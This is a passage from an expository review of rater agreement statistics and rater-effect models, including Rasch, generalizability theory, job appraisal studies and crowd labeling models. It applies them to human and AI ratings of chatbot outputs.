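Here p_o is the proportion of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater used each category. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines a coefficient for any number of raters, α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement within items and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. The table gives the coefficients for the worked example.

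| Coefficient | A and B | With C | Does a severity difference lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) | 0.77 | −0.38 | Yes |
| ICC(2,k) | 0.87 | −5.00 | Yes |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | −0.33 | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.71 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa, exact scores | −0.23 | −0.33 (A and C) | Yes |
| Kappa with squared weights | 0.71 | −1.00 (A and C) | Yes |

The consistency ICC leaves the rater variance out of the denominator, so it ignores severity. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting it beside ICC(2,1), because a clear gap between the two, such as 1.00 versus 0.77, indicates a severity difference. Plain kappa is the least informative statistic for this table, because A and B never give a reply the same score, so their kappa is almost as low as that of A and C, who disagree about everything.

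None of these coefficients can show by itself that raters use different definitions. C might value brevity, might have read the scale backwards, with 1 as the best score, or might have been careless that day. All three would produce the same table and therefore the same coefficients.

A low coefficient can also mean that the items hardly differ. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyses scores that OpenAI's raters gave to summaries of news articles. When two raters scored the same summary's factual accuracy from 1 to 7, they gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.50. Most scores were near the top of the scale, so the raters would often have agreed by chance.

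A negative alpha may point to systematic disagreement among raters, which Krippendorff names as one cause, but he names sampling error as another. Jafari and colleagues found an alpha of −0.203 on one criterion when psychiatrists rated chatbot replies, but they needed interviews to learn what the psychiatrists disagreed about.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends the same split to more sources of variation. A facet is any systematic source of variation other than the thing measured, such as the rater, the occasion or the question. Researchers estimate the variance due to each facet and each combination of facets, then use these estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as three raters on two occasions.

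The theory treats the raters in a study as a sample from a larger pool of interchangeable raters. It estimates how much raters in the pool differ in how they order items, but it doesn't describe any one rater's standard.

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two human raters and seven AI raters scored essays by 30 writers, with two writing tasks of each type. The second task lets the analysis separate a rater's consistent preference for certain writers from the rest of the residual. A rater's reaction to one essay still can't be separated from error, because that would require scoring the same essay again.

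Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, call a source of variation a "hidden facet" if it matters but is missing from the analysis, often because the data contain only one example of it. For example, occasion is a hidden facet when raters judge everything only once. They studied job ratings, where estimates of how much scores depend on the rater vary widely. They treat the interaction between rater and employee as a systematic effect but still count it as a source of unreliability, which makes sense if the aim is a score that would hold with any rater. Under this approach, reliability can be low even when each rater applies a clear standard without mistakes.

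### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory measures the interaction. The many-facet Rasch model, which is common in the scoring of exams, leaves it out and treats signs of it as a warning. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe a version for AI outputs. With terms for output i, criterion c, rater j and score k, the usual form is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_c - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

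Here θ_i is the output's quality, δ_c is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ_j is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to score k. Raising a rater's severity by 0.5 lowers the odds of giving a 4 instead of a 3 by about 39%, whatever the output. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let each rater have different thresholds, so that a rater who avoids the ends of the scale doesn't look lenient or severe.

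The model assumes that all the raters are measuring the same quality and that each is equally severe on every item. It also requires enough overlap in the items they score to compare raters. If two groups of raters score separate sets of items, there is no way to tell from the ratings whether one group is stricter or its items are worse.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that in this tradition the data have to fit the model. If they don't, researchers treat the poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept, rather than adding terms until the model fits. To check a rater, they subtract the model's prediction from each score, divide the difference by its expected size, square it, and average the squares. The average should be near 1. A much higher value means that the quality of the items and the rater's severity don't explain the rater's scores.

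Rater C would probably show misfit, but so would someone who scored at random. Their residuals help to tell them apart. C's rise steadily from −2 for the first reply to +2 for the last, which might match a feature such as length, while a random rater's should follow no feature. An analyst can extend this comparison by looking for groups of raters with similar residuals. But misfit is always relative to the other raters, so if half scored like A and half like C, neither group would stand out.

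Checks on the model as a whole can miss a rater who uses a different standard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to human and AI ratings of summaries, then reports the average prediction error and how well the scores distinguish the summaries. Both figures could look acceptable even if one rater in twenty used a different standard.

In the OpenAI data, 15 raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers. Raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be severe, and raters 2, 6 and 8 lenient. The ranking of the sources changed after correcting for rater effects. A language model trained on human feedback ranked third on the raw averages, but it had already moved up to second in a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, so correcting for severity can't explain the whole change. A rater's estimated severity also varied between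 sources. Small samples explain part of this variation, but any real variation is a rater-by-item interaction, which subtracting one severity value per rater won't remove.

Sachdeva and Boudol show that raters who order items alike may still use the questions differently. In their data, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Nine AI models rated 5,990 of the comments. Scores based on the AI ratings ranked the comments much as scores based on the human ratings did, with a correlation of 0.92. But it took much stronger evidence for the AI models than for the people to agree that a comment was dehumanising, violent or genocidal.

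On the question about violence, agreement among the AI raters was high (alpha = 0.76), but the thresholds between the five answer options were out of order, so high agreement didn't mean that the scale worked. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest merging answer options to fix such problems, as the collection's creators had already done for the human ratings.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein popularized a similar split in *Noise* (2021). Level noise is the difference in average severity between judges. Pattern noise is the difference in how they respond to particular cases, such as one judge being unusually hard on fraud. Occasion noise is the difference between one judge's decisions on the same case at different times. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for cancer specialists, gives the formula: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where pattern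 noise includes occasion noise.

Their best-known example comes from *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). Interviewers asked US federal judges to sentence the offenders in 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery and fraud, and the analysis covered 208 judges. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record. The average prison term was seven years, but *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) reports that two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average for the same case.

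Differences between cases accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms, differences in the judges' average severity for 21%, and interactions for 34%. Pattern noise is the largest of the three types of noise, according to slides published by the National Academies, and the 34% seems consistent with that. But no judge sentenced the same case twice, so this figure includes an unknown amount of occasion noise.

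Each judge saw eight robberies and eight frauds, which partly substitutes for repeat ratings. If a judge was consistently harder on robbery than colleagues were, the difference would appear across many cases. If the 34% were pure noise, each feature with two values, such as robbery or fraud, would account for about a fifteenth of it by chance, or just over two percentage points. The type of crime accounted for 11.7 points and the offender's record for 4.8, while the other four features each accounted for between 1.0 and 2.3.

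Clancy and colleagues conclude that judges differ in how serious they consider white-collar crime, but differences in judges' overall severity may explain part of this result. Robberies received about 117 months on average and frauds 51, so a judge who made every sentence 50% longer would add 58 months to a typical robbery sentence and 26 to a typical fraud sentence. In a model where severity adds a constant number of months, this difference would appear as an interaction between judge and crime.

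The judges' answers about their goals are more direct evidence that they defined the task differently. When interviewers asked about a young first offender who had been an accomplice in a robbery, 39% of judges wanted mainly to deter others, 25% to rehabilitate the offender, and 18% to deter the offender from reoffending. The rest chose retribution or keeping the offender off the streets. In most of the cases, no goal had a majority.

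Kahneman and colleagues would still call the resulting differences noise, because they use the word for unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical. That is reasonable from the defendants' point of view. They don't choose their judge, so a stable difference between judges is as arbitrary to them as a judge's bad mood. But only occasion noise is noise in the narrower sense of variation that a repeat judgment would change. Level noise is a difference in severity, and the stable part of pattern noise is a rater-by-item interaction, so a judge who always aims to rehabilitate can add to system noise while being perfectly consistent.

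*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) restricts label noise to cases where the recorded label differs from what the rater really judged, and treats differences in interpretation separately. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applies a broader definition to AI, under which a rater with a different but consistent idea of common sense adds noise, just as a careless one does. It reports level and pattern noise in two benchmarks and finds that this noise can change the measured performance of systems such as ChatGPT.

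As with chatbot ratings, whether a stable difference is unwanted depends on the target. The judges' different goals are a fault if the judges are supposed to apply one sentencing policy, but not if the aim is to learn what they think a sentence should achieve.

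## What studies of job performance appraisal found about raters

Companies use job appraisals to set pay, choose whom to promote and check whether their hiring tests work. Psychologists have spent decades studying what makes appraisal scores vary. The items being rated are employees, and the raters are mostly their bosses and colleagues. Studies have repeatedly found that a score depends heavily on who gives it. Researchers still disagree about whether this is bias or whether raters see and value different parts of the job.

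### How much of a score comes from the rater

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed scores for two samples of managers. Two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager each scored the manager's performance on three dimensions. The researchers divided the variance in these scores among five sources. The table combines two of them, the manager's general performance and performance on the particular dimension.

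| Source of variance | 2,350 managers | 2,142 managers |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| The rater's idiosyncratic tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The fifth source of variance, the rater's position in the organisation, had a small effect on scores from bosses and subordinates and none on scores from peers. The individual rater accounted for two to three times as much of the variance as the manager's performance did.

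Estimates like these come from patterns of correlation. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, report the correlations for another 22,420 managers. When one rater scored a manager on two different dimensions, the scores correlated at 0.81 on average. When two raters scored the same manager on the same dimension, the correlation was only 0.21, barely above the 0.15 for different raters and different dimensions. A peer's rating of someone's technical work therefore predicted that peer's rating of the person's social skills much better than it predicted anyone else's rating of the technical work. The analysis attributes what all the raters' scores have in common to the manager, and what is shared only among one rater's scores to that rater.

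The rater's share reflects more than differences in how raters define the task. It also includes severity, since a harsh boss lowers all three scores, and the rater's opinion of this particular manager, which is a rater-by-item interaction. It can include mood too, because a rater who completes the whole form on a bad day may mark everything down. The "random error" in the table covers only inconsistencies within a form.

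In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues reanalyzed the supervisors' scores from their earlier study of job ratings. At a British manufacturer, 244 supervisors had rated 392 managers. Because some supervisors had rated several managers, the researchers could separate differences in severity from the interaction between supervisor and manager. Severity accounted for 17% to 22% of the variance, depending on how the researchers averaged the scores, and the interaction for 26% to 34%. The managers' general performance accounted for 29% to 50%, and their strengths and weaknesses on particular dimensions for about 1%, although the company had designed the form around those dimensions.

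### How well two supervisors agree

The best-known figure in this field comes from a 1996 meta-analysis of 40 studies, in which Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt found a correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' scores for the same employees' overall performance. Different employees usually have different pairs of supervisors, so differences in how severely supervisors score lower the correlation, as do differences in how they rank employees.

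Jackson and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 in their two samples, for scores averaged over about two supervisors per manager. An average should be more reliable than a single score. If one supervisor's score had a reliability of 0.52, the average of two should reach about 0.68, well above what Jackson and colleagues found.

Agreement also varies with the job and the purpose of the appraisal. In *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024) combined 132 samples using a method that stops the largest studies from dominating the estimate. They found a correlation of 0.68 for jobs outside management and advise researchers not to use a single average for all jobs. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) found 0.61 for scores that researchers collected for a study and 0.45 for scores that companies collected for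 administrative use. Supervisors may score more candidly when nobody's pay depends on the result, although the two kinds of appraisal may differ in other ways.

### Halo or a different view of the job

The older explanation for the rater's share is halo, in which one overall impression affects all of a rater's scores. Edward Thorndike complained in 1920 that raters could not judge separate aspects of a person independently. Many statistical models of appraisal have built on this idea. They treat a score as the employee's true performance plus the rater's bias plus random error, and they count any judgment a rater doesn't share with other raters as bias.

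In *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) argue instead that raters in different positions may all be accurate even when their scores disagree. Their example is a graduate student who teaches an introductory class, works alongside other students and attends a professor's seminar. The class, the fellow students and the professor each see different behaviour and want different things from the student.

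If the distinctive part of supervisors' scores were only bias, it shouldn't correlate with independent measures of ability. Lance and colleagues tested this in 1992 with 261 US Air Force mechanics who had rated themselves and been rated by a supervisor and peers. They compared the distinctive part of each group's scores with the mechanics' aptitude, technical-school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of the 16 correlations were statistically significant and in the expected direction. A second study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties gave similar results. In a third, with 440 participants in an executive MBA programme, the subordinates' view correlated most strongly with measures of leadership and the peers' view with measures of interpersonal skill.

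This is good evidence that the differences between groups contain some information about the job, but they may also contain bias, and half of the first study's correlations fell short. A supervisor who knew a mechanic's school grades might also have let them influence the score, which would produce a correlation even if the supervisor had no better view of the work. The tests also concern what supervisors see as a group, so they do little to explain why two supervisors of the same person disagree. That kind of disagreement is closer to the one between two raters of a chatbot's reply.

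Hoffman and colleagues estimated how much of the variance in ratings came from the rater's group and how much from the individual rater. Their model assumed that each rater had a separate impression of the manager being rated, and that the impressions of two bosses, or two peers, could overlap without being identical. On average across two large samples, the rater's group accounted for 22% of the variance and the individual rater for 55%. The manager's general performance accounted for 3.5%, the separate dimensions of performance for 7%, and error for most of the rest.

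The 22% is almost three times Scullen and colleagues' estimate for groups, which Hoffman and colleagues put at about 8%. Hoffman and colleagues attribute the difference to a statistical method that can count variance as the employee's when it belongs to groups of raters. The studies disagree about how much variance all raters shared and how much was shared only within a group, but the two amounts add up to almost the same total in both, at 31% and 32%.

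Only part of the 22% is a difference in perspective. After correction for measurement error, the bosses' view correlated with the peers' at 0.86 and with the subordinates' at 0.55. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that the three groups' views share about half their variance on average, so the part that belongs to one group alone may be nearer 11%. Bosses may agree more with peers than with subordinates because people one level apart see more of the same behaviour than people two levels apart, or because bosses and peers share a bias.

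In their earlier study, which included bosses, peers, subordinates and the managers themselves, Jackson and colleagues found still larger differences between groups, from 31% to 58% of the variance. Part of this arose because some groups scored everyone higher. When the researchers averaged each rater's answers within a dimension, differences between groups over particular managers accounted for 26% of the variance in one sample and 19% in the other. Individual raters accounted for 17% or less. These results may differ from those of other studies partly because the managers' self-ratings counted as a group. Each manager had only one self-rating, so any quirk in a manager's self-image looked like a group difference.

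They also tested a popular explanation for the differences, that bosses and peers care about different dimensions. If bosses looked mainly at results and peers at cooperation, the researchers expected the gap between their scores to change from one dimension to another. These changes accounted for less than 2% of the variance. They conclude that each group forms an overall impression and more or less ignores the dimensions.

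The result doesn't rule out the possibility that bosses and peers define good performance differently. Suppose a boss forms an overall impression mainly from results, a peer forms one mainly from cooperation, and the halo effect then shifts all of each rater's scores to match that impression. The gap between their scores would be the same on every dimension. To find out what goes into an overall impression, researchers need to know exactly what the rater saw.

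### Whether rater variance is error

In 2000 two groups of psychologists argued about what the figure of 0.52 means. Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon argued that agreement between raters measures reliability only if the raters are interchangeable, like two versions of one test, and disagree only at random. *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings* (Rotundo and Sackett, 2002) summarises their argument that raters differ systematically in what they observe, how expertly they interpret it, how they evaluate it, and what else they know about the employee. Murphy and DeShon accepted that these differences can add to measurement error, but denied that the error is random.

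Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied that agreement between raters "is the only appropriate reliability coefficient" for correcting the results of studies that use appraisals. They considered severity, halo, random slips and passing moods to be error, and argued that agreement between raters accounts for all of them.

The argument has practical consequences because researchers use reliability to correct correlations. If a hiring test correlates at r with supervisors' scores, and the scores have reliability R, the standard estimate of the test's correlation with true performance is

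$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R}}$$

A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.42 if R is 0.52, but only 0.36 if R is 0.69. Counting too much of the rater's share as error therefore makes hiring tests look better than they are.

Lance and colleagues would use a much higher reliability. They point out that 0.52 leaves out accurate information that only one rater has, and includes biases that raters share. They prefer figures like the 0.89 from their data, which is the average part of each score that their model could explain. But that calculation counts everything consistent in a rater's scores as reliable, including pure halo, as when a boss gives a friend top marks on every line.

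Jackson and colleagues took an intermediate figure from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates perform several staged exercises. In two studies of such centres, at least 34% to 38% of the variance came from assessors noticing that candidates did better in some exercises than in others. Jackson and colleagues assumed that a similar proportion of the systematic differences between supervisors reflects real differences in what they had seen. Counting that proportion as reliable variance instead of error raised reliability from 0.50 to as much as 0.69 in one sample and from 0.49 to 0.66 in the other. They present this as an illustration, since nobody has measured the proportion for ordinary supervisors.

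Whether to count differences between groups of raters as error depends partly on how the scores will be used. In the earlier study, Jackson and colleagues calculated the reliability of the same scores in two ways. Reliability was at least 0.81 when they counted the differences between bosses, peers and other groups as part of what they wanted to measure. When they counted those differences as error, it was at most 0.34 in one sample and 0.60 in the other. A company that wants to tell managers how each group sees them has reason to use the first calculation, but one that wants a single score that doesn't depend on who was asked has to use the second.

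### Inferring what each rater values

Policy capturing tests directly whether raters weigh the same facts differently. The researcher writes descriptions of imaginary employees, asks people to score them, and works out from each person's scores how much weight that person gave to each kind of information. The annotator policy models that Oesterling and colleagues fitted to safety labels follow the same logic, but in policy capturing the researcher controls the descriptions and can make sure that good work and good behaviour don't always occur together.

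Rotundo and Sackett used three kinds of behaviour. Task performance is doing the job itself, such as giving customers the right change. Citizenship is helping the organisation in other ways, such as attending its events or making suggestions. Counterproductive behaviour is voluntary conduct that does harm, such as spreading rumours about coworkers. Before the main study, 85 business students with work experience judged how good or bad each behaviour was, so the researchers could vary all three kinds by about the same amount.

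The raters were 504 managers from 15 organisations in the United States and Canada, who supervised accountants, nurses, administrative assistants, cashiers or machine operators. Each read 34 profiles, two of them repeats, and scored the person's overall performance from 1 to 5. One profile described a cashier called Rob who rarely made errors with change, always attended functions for the store's benefit and never gossiped about other cashiers. The researchers combined the behaviours at random, then fitted an equation to each manager's scores:

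$$\text{overall score} = w_T\,\text{task} + w_C\,\text{citizenship} + w_D\,\text{counterproductive} + \text{error}$$

The managers' average weights were 0.50 for task performance, 0.29 for citizenship and −0.52 for counterproductive behaviour. Every variable is in standard deviations, so a weight of 0.50 means that an employee one standard deviation better at the task gets an overall score half a standard deviation higher. Individual managers' weights for task performance ranged from 0.02 to 0.79, so at least one manager seemed almost indifferent to how well people did their jobs.

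A clustering program, which groups people with similar weights, sorted the managers into three groups.

| What the group weighted most | Managers | Task | Citizenship | Counterproductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 54 | 0.67 | 0.19 | −0.36 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 33 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.68 |
| Both about equally | 417 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.53 |

An employee who is average in citizenship but one standard deviation above average in both task performance and counterproductive behaviour would be rated differently by the two groups. Compared with an employee who is average in everything, this person would rate 0.31 standard deviations higher under the task-focused group's weights (0.67 − 0.36) and 0.38 lower under the weights of the group most concerned with bad behaviour. The two groups of managers would therefore rank these employees in opposite orders after reading identical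 descriptions.

The third group contains 83% of the managers, so most of them weighed the three kinds of behaviour in roughly the same way. This supports a more modest claim than Rotundo and Sackett's conclusion that managers don't share a common policy. The managers may also vary continuously rather than fall into distinct types, because a clustering program produces groups either way. When the researchers ran the program separately for each job, it found two groups each time, and for the cashiers' managers, the larger group gave equal weight to tasks and bad behaviour.

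Some of the spread in the weights is also chance. Each manager's equation is based on 32 different profiles and explains, on average, 66% of the variance in that manager's scores. By a rough calculation, that gives each weight a standard error of up to 0.11. Across managers, the weights had standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13, which is not much more than chance could produce if everyone had the same policy. A further analysis found more variation than chance would explain for most of the weights in most jobs. Some of the differences are therefore real, but the extreme values are probably exaggerated.

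Scores for the two repeated profiles correlated with the original scores at 0.75. Different managers' scores correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.79, depending on the job. Managers therefore appeared to agree with each other about as well as they agreed with their own scores from a few minutes earlier. Two repeats are too few for a firm comparison, but the result also suggests that much of the disagreement in this study was noise.

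The differences in managers' weights were hard to predict. Managers in the same organisation were no more alike in their weights than managers in different ones, and there were no significant differences between jobs. Of 64 possible relationships between the weights and managers' age, sex, experience and education, seven were statistically significant, when about three would be expected by chance. The managers seem to have brought their own ideas of good performance with them.

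### From employees to chatbot replies

The shares that Scullen and colleagues found shouldn't be applied to ratings of AI outputs, because two supervisors rarely see the same behaviour. One may know an employee from meetings with clients and the other from managing deliveries. Raters of a chatbot's reply all read the same text, which should raise agreement. Some appraisal research supports this. A 2014 study that Jackson and colleagues cite found agreement of around 0.80 when two raters watched the same person at the same time in the same setting, as happens in some healthcare and safety work. Rotundo and Sackett's managers, who all read the same profiles, also agreed more than the usual 0.52. That comparison somewhat overstates their agreement, because the profiles were only a few sentences long and included both very good and very bad employees, which makes high correlations easier to reach.

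The other differences on Murphy and DeShon's list can remain even when raters read the same text. A programmer may spot a bug in a reply that a less expert rater misses. One rater may look up a claim that another accepts without checking. Two raters who notice the same things may still weigh them differently, as the managers in the smaller groups did.

The stakes in job appraisal are less comparable to those in rating AI outputs. A boss who gives a low score may have to face the employee the next day, or may want to protect the team's budget, and neither problem arises with a chatbot. But paid raters have interests of their own. If a project drops people who often disagree with their colleagues, a rater has a reason to guess what the others will say. Agreement would then go up even if the raters still didn't share a definition.

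Halo is a risk wherever raters give several scores to one reply. A rater might give a fluent answer a high mark for correctness without checking it. Developers can look for this by comparing correlations, as Hoffman and colleagues did. If one rater's marks for correctness and clarity correlate much more strongly than two raters' marks for correctness, raters are probably recording their overall impressions under separate headings.

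Policy capturing is the easiest method to apply to AI outputs, since its raters already judge short texts. A developer could write replies in which length, accuracy and friendliness vary independently, ask raters which are most helpful, and estimate how much weight each rater gives each quality. The main obstacle is the number of replies each rater would have to judge. If the equations fitted as well as Rotundo and Sackett's did, reducing the standard error of each weight from 0.11 to 0.05 would take about 140 replies instead of 32.

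## Finding groups of raters who share a standard

Comparing raters with the average can miss a split between two large groups. To find such a split, researchers compare raters with each other and look for people whose labels rise and fall together. If those people share a standard that others don't, they form a school of thought.

### Correlating raters instead of questions

Psychologists normally use factor analysis to study tests. They correlate every question with every other question across many people, then look for a few underlying factors, such as vocabulary, that could explain the correlations. To find groups of raters who share a standard, researchers apply the same method to raters, correlating every rater with every other rater across many items. This removes differences in severity, since scoring every item a point lower doesn't change a correlation.

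Suppose 20 raters grade a large set of essays, and ten care more about ideas while the other ten care more about grammar. In each rater's grades, 36% of the variance reflects merits that all 20 recognise, 25% reflects the standard shared by the rater's group, and the other 39% is noise or personal taste. Two raters from the same group then correlate at 0.61 (0.36 + 0.25), and two from different groups correlate at 0.36.

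A factor's eigenvalue is its size, measured in units of the total variance of one rater's grades. In this example the largest eigenvalue is 10.1, the next is 2.9, and the other eighteen are 0.39 each. Every rater's grades rise with the largest factor, so it represents the general merit that all 20 recognise. The second factor separates the two schools because it raises the grades of one and lowers those of the other. If all 20 raters had shared one standard and correlated at 0.36, there would be one eigenvalue of 7.8 and nineteen of 0.64, with no second factor.

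Cluster analysis uses the same correlations but usually puts each rater in exactly one group, while factor analysis can show that a rater cares about both ideas and grammar.

### Five schools of essay grading

The classic study of this kind is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a report for the Educational Testing Service in the United States. The researchers wanted the people who judge student writing for college admission to agree more closely, and thought the first step was to find out why they disagreed. They recruited 53 distinguished raters from six fields: English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The raters graded 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The researchers imposed no criteria because they wanted to see how opinions differ when nobody controls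 the grading.

There were nine possible grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven of them. No paper received fewer than five. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because with 53 raters a single unusual grade can lengthen a paper's list. The median correlation between two raters is a better measure of agreement, and at 0.31 it is still low.

Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis to find five schools of thought among the raters. The correlations showed which raters agreed but not why, so the researchers interpreted the schools using the comments that raters had written on the papers. Each school cared most about a different quality: ideas, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), organization, wording, or personal style. A lively, original paper full of spelling mistakes could therefore get a high grade from one school and a low grade from another, even if every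 rater read it carefully.

The raters' own comments are more direct evidence of why they disagree than the chatbot replies from which Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes. But the comments aren't conclusive. A spelling mistake is easier to mark than a weak argument, so a rater may comment on spelling without giving it much weight in the grade.

The schools explain only part of the disagreement. Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in grades was random or came from the preferences of individual raters. Most pairs of raters belong to different schools, so the median correlation suggests that general merit accounts for roughly 30% of the variation. That leaves at most about a fifth for the schools. Even with every rater sorted into the right school, raters within a school would still have disagreed a good deal.

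The schools of thought don't appear to match the raters' professions either. Raters in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with others in their own field. If lawyers had their own standard, for example, they should have agreed best with other lawyers. English teachers may grade more consistently, and less noise in their grades would raise their correlation with everyone, whatever standard they used.

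Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, analysed the grades that 20 raters gave to 38 essays. They found a large general factor, which indicates considerable agreement, and three weak factors that suggested schools of thought among the raters. They warned that these three groups might be due to chance.

The warning was reasonable with so few essays. In the example of ideas and grammar, the correlation was 0.25 higher within a school than between schools. That difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error with 38 essays, but about four times with 300. Using many raters helps, because a real school affects many correlations at once, but it also makes it more likely that some raters will look like a group by chance.

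### Raters as directions and cut-offs

Many AI projects collect yes-or-no labels instead of grades. Correlations between such labels depend partly on the raters' cut-offs. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), built a model that estimates cut-offs separately from what each rater looks for. They applied it to images, but nothing in the central formula is specific to images:

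$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ says yes to item } i) = \Phi\left(\frac{w_j \cdot x_i - \tau_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

Here x_i lists the item's features as numbers, and w_j, the rater's direction, gives the relative weight of each feature. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. It then subtracts the rater's cut-off τ_j and divides by the rater's noise σ_j. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

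Suppose an item scores 1 for colour and −0.5 for height, and two raters both have a cut-off of 0 and noise of 1. The rater who looks only at colour says yes 84% of the time, and the one who looks only at height says yes 31%. Raising a rater's cut-off makes yes less likely for every item, while changing the direction can reverse the rater's ranking of two items.

This method infers the features from the labels, along with the weights and cut-offs, whereas the annotator policy models described earlier start from a prepared list of concepts. A program holds the features fixed while it adjusts the raters' parameters to fit the labels, then holds those parameters fixed while it adjusts the features. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle, usually within 20 rounds. The features have no names, so a researcher has to look at the items to work out what each feature represents.

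To check the method, Welinder and colleagues created groups of raters whose rules they knew. They made 200 pictures of artificial objects called greebles, which belonged to two classes, and had 20 raters label each picture. They told some raters to separate the classes by height and others by colour. The taller class was usually greener, so the two rules mostly gave the same answer. Given the settings used to generate the pictures, raters who applied different rules without error would have disagreed on only about 19% of them.

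The program nevertheless found two groups of raters, matching the instructions they had received. A few people had given inverted labels because the instructions about colour were ambiguous, so the program reversed their directions. Without knowing the instructions, the researchers couldn't have told these people from raters who really preferred the opposite.

### Three groups and the word "duck"

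In another experiment, Welinder and colleagues asked raters whether they could see a duck in each of 240 images. The images included 50 photographs each of mallards, American black ducks, Canada geese and red-necked grebes. The other 40 images had no birds, or only birds too small to see clearly. Forty raters labeled each image.

The raters fell into roughly three groups, plus a few people who agreed with nobody. One group accepted only ducks, another accepted ducks and grebes, and the third accepted ducks, grebes and geese. The researchers counted only mallards and American black ducks as ducks. The table shows how well each group would have matched that definition if its members had applied their own rule perfectly.

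| What the group called a duck | Images it would accept | Match with the researchers' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks only | 100 | 100% |
| Ducks and grebes | 150 | 79% |
| Ducks, grebes and geese | 200 | 58% |

Majority vote labelled 68.3% of the images correctly by the researchers' definition. GLAD, an earlier method that estimates each rater's skill and each image's difficulty, labelled 60.4% correctly, and Welinder and colleagues' model labelled 75.4% correctly. Modelling different standards therefore helped, but a person who mistook every grebe for a duck and made no other mistakes would have done slightly better than the model.

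All three scores depend on a definition of "duck" that came from outside the labels. If the researchers had used the same labels to find which images showed a waterbird, the group that accepted geese and grebes would have been right, and the strict group would have been wrong on half the birds.

The groups may also differ more in what they know about birds than in how they define a duck. Welinder and colleagues expected some raters to confuse ducks with other birds, and even the strict group had more trouble with grebes than with geese, which have distinctive long black necks. Someone who can't recognise a grebe gives the same labels as someone who uses "duck" loosely for any small waterbird. Showing them both a field guide would probably change only the first person's answers.

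A researcher may also find that no group uses the standard they have in mind. In *Parting Crowds*, Kairam and Heer (2016) clustered people who had marked entities, such as names of people and places, in Wikipedia articles and tweets. They found groups with different but valid interpretations of the task. When they plotted the raters alongside expert labels, no single cluster surrounded the expert labels in either collection, and the groups differed from the experts in systematic ways. A developer couldn't have obtained the experts' standard by keeping only the best group.

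### Testing whether one answer key fits everyone

Anthropologists often have no expert labels. If they ask people in a town which diseases are contagious, they want to know what the community believes, and only its members can tell them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory in *Culture as Consensus* to infer the community's answers and each person's knowledge of them at the same time.

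The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that all the questions are about equally difficult. Rater i knows an answer with probability D_i and otherwise guesses among L options. Two raters certainly match if both know the answer. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, so they match by luck one time in L. The chance that they give the same answer is therefore

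$$P(\text{match}) = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}$$

Suppose three people answer a long true-or-false questionnaire. The first and second match on 86% of questions, the first and third on 81.5%, and the second and third on 78%. The formula then gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 for the products of each pair's knowledge levels, and the only positive levels that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the first, second and third person. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, and factor analysis finds the levels that fit best. The method then infers the answer key, giving more weight to people who seem to know more.

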